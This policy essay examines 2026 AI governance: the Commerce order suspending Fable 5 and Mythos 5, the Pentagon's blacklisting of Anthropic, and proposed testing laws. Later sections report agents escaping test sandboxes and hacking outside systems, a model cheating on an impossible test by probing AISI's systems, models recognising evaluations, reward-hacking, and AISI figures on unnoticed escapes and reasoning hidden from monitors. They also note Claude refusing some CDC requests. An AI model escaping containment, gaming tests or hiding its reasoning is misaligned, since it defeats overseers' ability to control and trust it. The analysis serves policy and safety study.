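The best way to judge whether a company means what it says is to look at what it does when its principles cost it money. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits. The company says the resulting blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A reputation for principle may win some customers back, but the refusal would have been an expensive way to get one. It is good evidence that Anthropic means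 what it says about surveillance and weapons. It is much weaker evidence about chip controls, because Anthropic would profit from the policy it supports on principle, so the case for those controls needs support from people who gain nothing from them.

### One country over the others

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and fears that it could make repression permanent. He therefore wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against AI-driven repression. He rejects the view that the United States should treat AI as an ordinary export and spread its own products around the world.

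Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and together deny both to adversaries. He credits American export controls on China with much of the US lead in AI and wants allies to adopt and tighten them. Members would also agree on compatible safety rules, work towards joint approval of AI-designed drugs, coordinate economic support when jobs disappear, and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wants at home. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally end up including every country.

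Critics of such plans fear that excluding rivals drives the race the coalition is supposed to win. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that countries without access to advanced AI may feel cornered and strike before a rival grows stronger. He cites Japan's war with Russia in 1904, Germany in 1914 and the Manhattan Project as cases where fear of a rival's technology fuelled escalation. He would rather spread access through open markets, international agreements or competitive open-source models, so that fewer governments feel threatened.

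Suppose a rival government rates lasting domination as a loss of 100, and sabotage of foreign data centres, including the retaliation, as a loss of 30. If it expects sabotage to work, it will attack once it thinks domination is more than 30 per cent likely. The more effective chip controls are, the higher that probability and the greater the risk of an attack. Amodei himself compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen, and a rival that accepts the comparison has a reason to attack.

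The historical record supports the prediction of a race better than that of war. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb rather than attacking. Amodei could also reply that rivals will compete with or without a coalition, and that selling chips to a repressive government would help it build the drones and surveillance he fears. His offer of membership is a real alternative for a country that mainly wants medicines, chips and protection, but a poor one for rulers who would have to give up the surveillance that keeps them in power. The AI Futures Project's proposed deal avoids this problem by including China from the start, though it would give governments more control over AI.

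The coalition plan also conflicts with Amodei's worry that governments could misuse AI at home. Its members would build large numbers of AI-powered drones for mutual defence, and a law would then be the main thing stopping a future government from using them domestically.

### What every remedy takes for granted

All these measures move power from one group to another, and each works only if the group that gains power uses it competently and fairly.

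| Measure | Who has to act competently and fairly |
|---|---|
| Off switch for autonomous weapons | Judges or a legal panel, and their engineers |
| Ban on autonomous weapons at home | The government whose power the ban limits |
| Mandatory testing of AI models | Regulators and the testers they authorise |
| Denying chips to adversaries | Trade officials, who also decide who counts as an adversary |
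| Broad access to AI | The companies that supply it, and officials who can cut it off |

Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 show how officials can use such powers under existing laws. They involve one company and one administration, so they are not evidence of how governments behave in general.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), it covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.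 Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the most detailed account of the grounds for the directive, and it comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. It reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

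Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It had never promised perfect safeguards, expected someone to find such a jailbreak eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch attacks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

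Fortune (2026) also reported that the government feared users could get around the safeguards. If that was the reason, a ban by nationality was a poor remedy, because an American can jailbreak a model as easily as a foreigner. The order also cut off access for defenders who use such models to find flaws before criminals do. After two weeks, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, which DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

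The following week the department lifted the restrictions on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had evaluated the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

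The government corrected itself within three weeks, which is quick for a regulator, and the commitments it obtained were reasonable. But it obtained them by shutting down a product, without publishing a technical case or giving the company a hearing first, and it can use the same threat again. Anthropic said it still wanted government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process. The June order supports that position in one respect, because the Commerce Department acted under existing powers. Without a new law, officials would keep a cruder power with fewer limits.

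The order also weakened the case for the coalition. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users of AI. An allied government that ran public services on Fable 5 would have lost them in an evening, with no say. If Washington treats allies' citizens the same way as adversaries' citizens, allies have less reason to rely on American AI or to avoid Chinese alternatives.

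### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the state uses of AI that Amodei fears most. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for more than a year the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

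That autumn, the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote surveillance law. The word "lawful" mattered because of the data broker loophole. If an agency can legally buy Americans' data in bulk, a contract for all lawful uses lets it analyse that data with AI.

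On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade all military contractors to do business with the company. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

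Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter a model in the middle of a military operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said its leaders had stated in December that officials would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. No commander would want to depend on that call. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers added in court that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital technology. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives, and Amodei himself does not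 think companies should have the last word.

The evidence contradicted much of the memo. Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped disputing this. Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was that the government did not trust it, chiefly because it had criticised the government in public.

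The government's conduct was inconsistent too. Hegseth had threatened both to banish Anthropic as a danger and to force it to help because it was needed. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. By April, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for national security. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the designation under the other law.

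| | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law defines as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether the definition covers Anthropic | No, because it openly enforced terms in a contract | Yes, because it trains Claude not to do certain tasks |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
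| Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |

According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The fear had some basis because Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

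Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) asks whether the Pentagon could now blacklist a transport company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

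The Pentagon could have met its legitimate need by buying AI from another company, as Lin said it was free to do, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Its ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went much further, and would have reached companies whose work for Anthropic had nothing to do with defence. Lin blocked that ban and Trump's government-wide order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

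Courts did limit the government, but they were least willing to do so during a war. In April, with American forces fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict. A government that wanted to misuse AI would have good reason to claim an emergency, so Amodei's remedies cannot rely on judges to act quickly then.

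The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is a particular problem for his rules on autonomous weapons. If a company trained a weapon to wait for a court's approval, the Pentagon could treat the product as a supply-chain risk because of that restriction. Developers would be much safer if Congress required the safeguard. A law would also settle who sets the limits on surveillance and weapons, which neither court decided.

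Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

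### Decisions made in alarm

Both disputes took place without mass unemployment. Leicht argues that governments will make worse decisions once AI starts to disrupt the economy. He expects a dangerous period, probably lasting years, between the widespread use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Politicians will be open to drastic measures during this period, some sensible and some disastrous, and their choices could shape how companies or states build superintelligence.

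He gives three reasons to expect bad choices. Human-level AI could displace white-collar workers across many regions, including young, wealthy and politically active people, and their anger could lead to crackdowns on the technology or to benefits the state cannot afford. Countries without access to advanced AI could provoke conflicts. Officials who already struggle to understand technology would face urgent warnings about everything at once, with little ability to tell which mattered.

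Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from public alarm. In June he wrote that evidence of AI's risks, its early economic effects and a backlash against unregulated AI had made policymakers unusually open to forward-looking action. The Great Depression offers some support to both men. Alarm in the United States helped make possible the Smoot-Hawley tariffs, which most economists think made matters worse, and five years later the Social Security system, which still exists.

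Leicht's argument depends on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence being long enough for politics to change. If AI reached superintelligence within months by improving itself, legislators might not have time to pass even bad laws. He also thinks it is too early to write detailed policies for superintelligence, because nobody knows what the systems or their risks will look like. He recommends working with parties and unions on AI's effects on jobs before positions harden, spreading access to AI between countries, and bringing people who understand the technology into government.

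Anthropic's proposed automatic benefits would partly protect against the kind of lawmaking he fears, because legislators would set the terms before anyone was angry. Export controls and supply-chain designations have no comparable safeguard. A minister can use them within hours, as the Commerce Department did in June, and a frightened public would probably reward a minister who did.

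## Proposals for testing, blocking and withstanding dangerous AI

The Commerce Department relied on export law to shut down Fable 5 in June. Amodei wants Congress to create a more careful power, modelled on the way the United States regulates aircraft. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design, and the agency can ground an aircraft that turns out to be dangerous. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would put their most capable AI models through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

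### What the comparison with aircraft assumes

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety practices, expecting the disclosures to help legislators target later laws. Amodei thinks that stage is over because "the risks are clearly here". His main example is Mythos Preview, which, according to Anthropic, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He wrote that biological risks might follow soon, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. In June, only his claim about hacking was based on events that had already happened.

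Certification works well for aircraft partly because engineers know how much load a wing has to bear and can bend one until it snaps. A wing also performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, and a flawed design does little harm to the public before an airline buys it. Testing AI before release would protect people equally well only if testers can measure the danger, the model behaves in the test as it will in use, and little can go wrong before release.

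### Anthropic's framework

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside Amodei's essay, would cover a company only if it trained models using more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion) and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on AI research would be exempt, however capable its model was. An agency would review the thresholds every year, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

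Companies would test for four risks: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. In *AI #173* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of these four but would add a catch-all category, since nobody knows what future models will be able to do.

The company would run the tests itself and publish the results, along with a report on its overall risks every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, it would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the company, use its most capable models and publish a review. The review would have to judge whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn resembled this, and it showed how much outsiders must still take on trust after such a review.

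A company that picks its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a common fund pay for the work. It concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. Ideally, a government agency would become able to do the evaluations itself.

Anthropic offers legislators options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could act if a company skipped the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards working. The agency could then fine the company, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent arbitrary decisions, Anthropic suggests barring the agency from acting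 on its own opinion of the danger, requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, and requiring it to go to court for every remedy. Under such rules, officials could not have shut down Fable 5 over a demonstration they had not published.

Amodei sees testing as one step in a progression of rules that began with transparency. Stricter rules would follow if the strongest systems came to resemble nuclear material. His example is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst outcome may be far more severe. He does not describe the stricter rules, but the comparison suggests requiring a licence to train or hold a model, since governments control who may produce and possess enriched uranium as well as who may sell it.

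Each step on this ladder comes only after evidence that it is needed. Amodei asked for mandatory testing only after Mythos Preview appeared, and that delay was tolerable because companies can patch software after somebody finds the flaws. Waiting would be much worse if the evidence for the next step were an engineered pandemic.

### From the framework to a draft bill

By November Anthropic had turned its ideas into a bill and was sharing it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Automated research, one of the four risks in the June framework, would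 not be a ground for blocking. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

The bill partly addresses an objection Mowshowitz raised in June. The framework allowed emergency action against "imminent" risks, and he pointed out that officials had just treated Fable 5 as an imminent risk, on 90 minutes' notice, when he could see none. The bill's dollar figure and the involvement of a judge would make that harder to do.

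They would also make it harder to stop a model that should be stopped. Before a release, the model would not yet have caused harm, so the department would have to persuade the judge with a forecast. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials might therefore have a power they could never use in time, which would suit companies worried about overreach more than people worried about the model.

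### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but Trahan has since revised it and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

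| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the safety standard | How government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | The company, reviewed by an independent evaluator | The company, in a published plan | Options ranging from fines to restrictions on models in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company, reviewed by registered evaluators | The company, in a published plan | A federal judge orders a halt at the Commerce Department's request |
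| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government, through licensing | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

The choice between MONITOR and FRONTIER is partly about who is harmed when the regulator is slow. MONITOR makes a company wait for officials to approve its model, so a backlog delays safe models, while FRONTIER lets the company release its model unless officials object, so dangerous models can be released during a backlog. The original FRONTIER Act allowed the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations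 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

SAFE would demand the most from government. Officials would work inside each company and test models before internal use and before release, so the plan depends on the state hiring people who can examine the most advanced systems. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that affected outsiders, which would give them a reason to be careful even where inspectors missed something. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay given the pace of AI progress METR has measured.

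All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. That is a change since the summer, when a draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had pressed Senate leaders on this issue in a September letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted the government to write binding safety standards and require independent audits. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the demand for binding standards.

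Companies already accept some testing voluntarily. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a June executive order invited them to submit models for federal review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. In September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of the largest developers signed an accord with Trump that covered internal and external safety auditors. The White House has since told the companies to hire the external auditors by 31 December. A law would matter most when an auditor reported a serious problem and the company still wanted to release the model.

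### What testers can measure

The best evidence that testers can measure danger comes from tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the result.

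| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The figures come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off and nobody was defending the network, so the test shows what an attacker could do with an unprotected model against a company that wasn't watching. Irregular, a security firm, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its "hard" challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenge in the hardest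 class.

Such tests cost little to run. Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, which is negligible for any company that Anthropic's thresholds cover. Any serious expense would come from delayed releases and from the experts who design the tests, though Trump has said that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A regulator would have to budget for continually replacing its tests.

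AISI's wrong prediction also supports an older objection to regulation, that officials often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated products. Amodei himself raises this objection and associates it with the economist Friedrich Hayek. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act, answers it with a competitive market of private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Private verifiers could update their tests faster than an agency can write rules. But if companies choose their verifiers, the verifiers also compete to please them, and Anthropic's remedy of assigning evaluators at random would remove much of the competition Freedman wants. Making verifiers pay when a model they had passed caused harm would preserve both competition and rigour, provided an insurer could price the risk.

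Officials also can't decide what to do from a score alone. The skill needed to break into Zero Energy also helps defenders find the same weaknesses, so blocking every model that had it would take a useful tool away from the people who protect hospitals and banks. Anthropic's framework is concerned with whether a model is dangerous *as deployed*, with its safeguards on. Testers would have to attack the safeguards to find out, and Anthropic and the government interpreted evidence from that kind of test very differently in June.

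### Danger before release

In July an OpenAI agent escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the two models the agent used was an unreleased prototype. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew OpenAI was responsible. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic revealed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

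Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched its records, used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI reports that during a test that a configuration error had made impossible to pass, a model trying to cheat went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

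These events weaken the assumption that little can go wrong before a model goes on sale. They also show a drawback of mandatory testing, because every new evaluator would be another organisation running powerful models with their safeguards off. That risk is fairly simple to address. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, and Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to meet security standards that match their level of access.

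A harder problem is what companies do with models they have not released. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's proposals "entirely ignore" internal development and use, which he considers one of the main ways things go wrong. That slightly overstates the gap, because the framework would require the six-monthly risk reports to cover any unreleased model substantially riskier than those on sale, and would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models. But no one would have to test a model before staff started using it, so a company could use a dangerous one for months before the next report was due.

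AISI's leaders raised the same concern in a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, they wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, that some of these models may never reach the market, and that officials may learn what AI can do only after a long delay. By August, Claude was doing most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A flaw in an internal model could therefore spread into the models it helps to build without any customer having used the flawed model.

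OpenAI says it already runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. *Alignment* means the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. The company designs and judges the evaluation itself, and nothing requires it to continue. Of the proposals in the table, only SAFE would make testing before internal use compulsory. Aviation offers a precedent for this, because the FAA regulates experimental flights as well as sales, and a manufacturer needs its permission before flying a prototype.

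Some campaigners think rules on selling powerful AI come too late, and want a worldwide restriction on developing it. They argue that a company that has trained a superintelligent system already has something dangerous, even if it is not allowed to sell the system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a similar view in September when they announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. The case for restricting development is strong if a model could do irreversible harm during testing. It is weaker if each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, because inspectors would then see problems emerge gradually.

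Restricting development also requires regulators to identify dangerous models before they are built. Sanders and Casar would define superintelligence partly as AI that can match human cognitive performance, but a company may not know it has built such a system until it tests it. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce but would also stop some harmless models. Testing models at several points during training, before internal use and again before release would be a compromise between the two positions.

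### Whether a test can reveal loss of control

Tests for loss of control, unlike tests for hacking, are meant to show what a model would choose to do, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. They did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of sampled sessions of real use, depending on the model.

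Evidence that a model suspects it is being tested does not prove that it behaves better as a result. But Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently afterwards, and that more capable models would probably hide this better. Passing an evaluation would then be the weakest evidence of safety for the most capable models, whose safety matters most.

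Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that want high scores and will cheat to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Tests are therefore a poor way to detect this tendency. A failed test is still useful evidence, since there is no obvious reason to expect a model that misbehaves in a test to be safer in use.

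The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before release cannot be the main safeguard. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, managing incidents and renewing permission periodically. Drug regulators do something similar when they collect reports of side effects after approval. The recommendation depends on people or other AI systems being able to see what a model is doing.

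A common way to monitor an AI model is to have another model review its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI tested several conditions that this method depends on and found that monitoring is becoming harder. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) gives the numbers.

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
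| Hardest mathematics problem solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempted escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Under 15 per cent | 45 per cent (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

A model's written reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor as the model gets better at reasoning without writing. The escape figures need careful reading, because AISI instructed the models to escape and tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The 45 per cent figure for unnoticed escapes excludes the 64 per cent of trials in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all trials. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

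The results are therefore much stronger evidence about ability than about intent. They are still a problem for any law that relies on live monitoring to catch what tests miss, especially since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the safeguards were weakening faster than they had expected. A regulator could require developers to show that their monitors still work on each new model.

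### Withstanding attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, patched software and screening by the companies that make DNA to order. They argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a persuasive email looks much the same whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. They also distrust plans that depend on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, since a single leak can defeat such plans.

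The rapid spread of hacking ability strengthens their case. AISI thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may reach comparable skill in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. No American agency could recall such a model, and its developer might be a foreign company that ignored American law. If AISI is right, blocking the release of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would give defenders perhaps a year, which would help only if they used it.

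Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to such defences. To guard against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for unfamiliar pathogens and stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers. To guard against hackers, it wants engineers to help water utilities and regional hospitals, a reserve of power-grid equipment that is slow to replace, and a national agency able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as today, each in less than a week. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, so the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. Anthropic wants to start now because they take years to build.

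Even these targets may be too modest. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took about 15 hours, so eleven such runs would fit into a week. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to patch flaws within hours and to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Large banks can probably patch that quickly, but small councils and clinics, where new practices spread slowly, will find it much harder. Anthropic's offer of outside engineers is aimed at them.

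Resilience helps less against an AI system that its own developer cannot control. Against that danger, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on methods used in other industries, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. The AI Futures Project replied that control without alignment is not enough. Overseers can contain a system while they understand what it is doing, but a system much more capable than they are may find gaps they never thought of.

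AISI's sandbox results partly support each side. Weak containment often failed against the newest model, and the trend favours the forecasters. But when escape required complicated steps, the monitor almost always detected the attempt, so strong containment still works on the models of 2026. AISI concludes that being able to track what AI agents are doing matters more because nobody has solved alignment, and both sides could accept that.

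Anthropic admits that its plans for withstanding a loss of control are much less mature than those for biology and hacking. It sees promise in building the capacity to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control and the infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. Mowshowitz found this very disappointing, and wants at least a search for such systems and a default of stopping them. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced AI to keep a working way to suspend or shut down their systems. That would help while a model ran on the company's own computers, but a copy that had reached someone else's would keep running until it was found.

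## How the case is made without predicting catastrophe

A working off switch is a small burden on a developer if nobody ever needs it, and it could prevent enormous harm if somebody does. Much of the case for acting early on AI has this form. The burden is small compared with the harm a measure might prevent, so an official can support it without deciding how likely a disaster is. How strongly this argument supports a measure depends on the official's decision rule, which might be to choose the policy with the highest expected value, minimize possible regret, guard against the worst case, keep options open, or wait for evidence.

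### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make the most complete attempt at such a case. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. *Optionality* is a government's ability to choose among several competent responses when the time comes, because it acquired information, staff and legal powers earlier. Their argument needs four assumptions:

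- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology that transforms society and has military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology arrives.

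None of the four predicts a catastrophe. The third predicts only that governments will intervene, and Winter and Bullock defend it by comparing AI with nuclear technology. They have some sympathy for the libertarian complaint that overregulating nuclear power caused deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI became as important in war as those weapons, even a government that disliked regulation would intervene, and an unprepared one would probably do it badly. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 is a fair example, since officials published no technical case for it. A libertarian can accept all this and still oppose every restriction on AI today.

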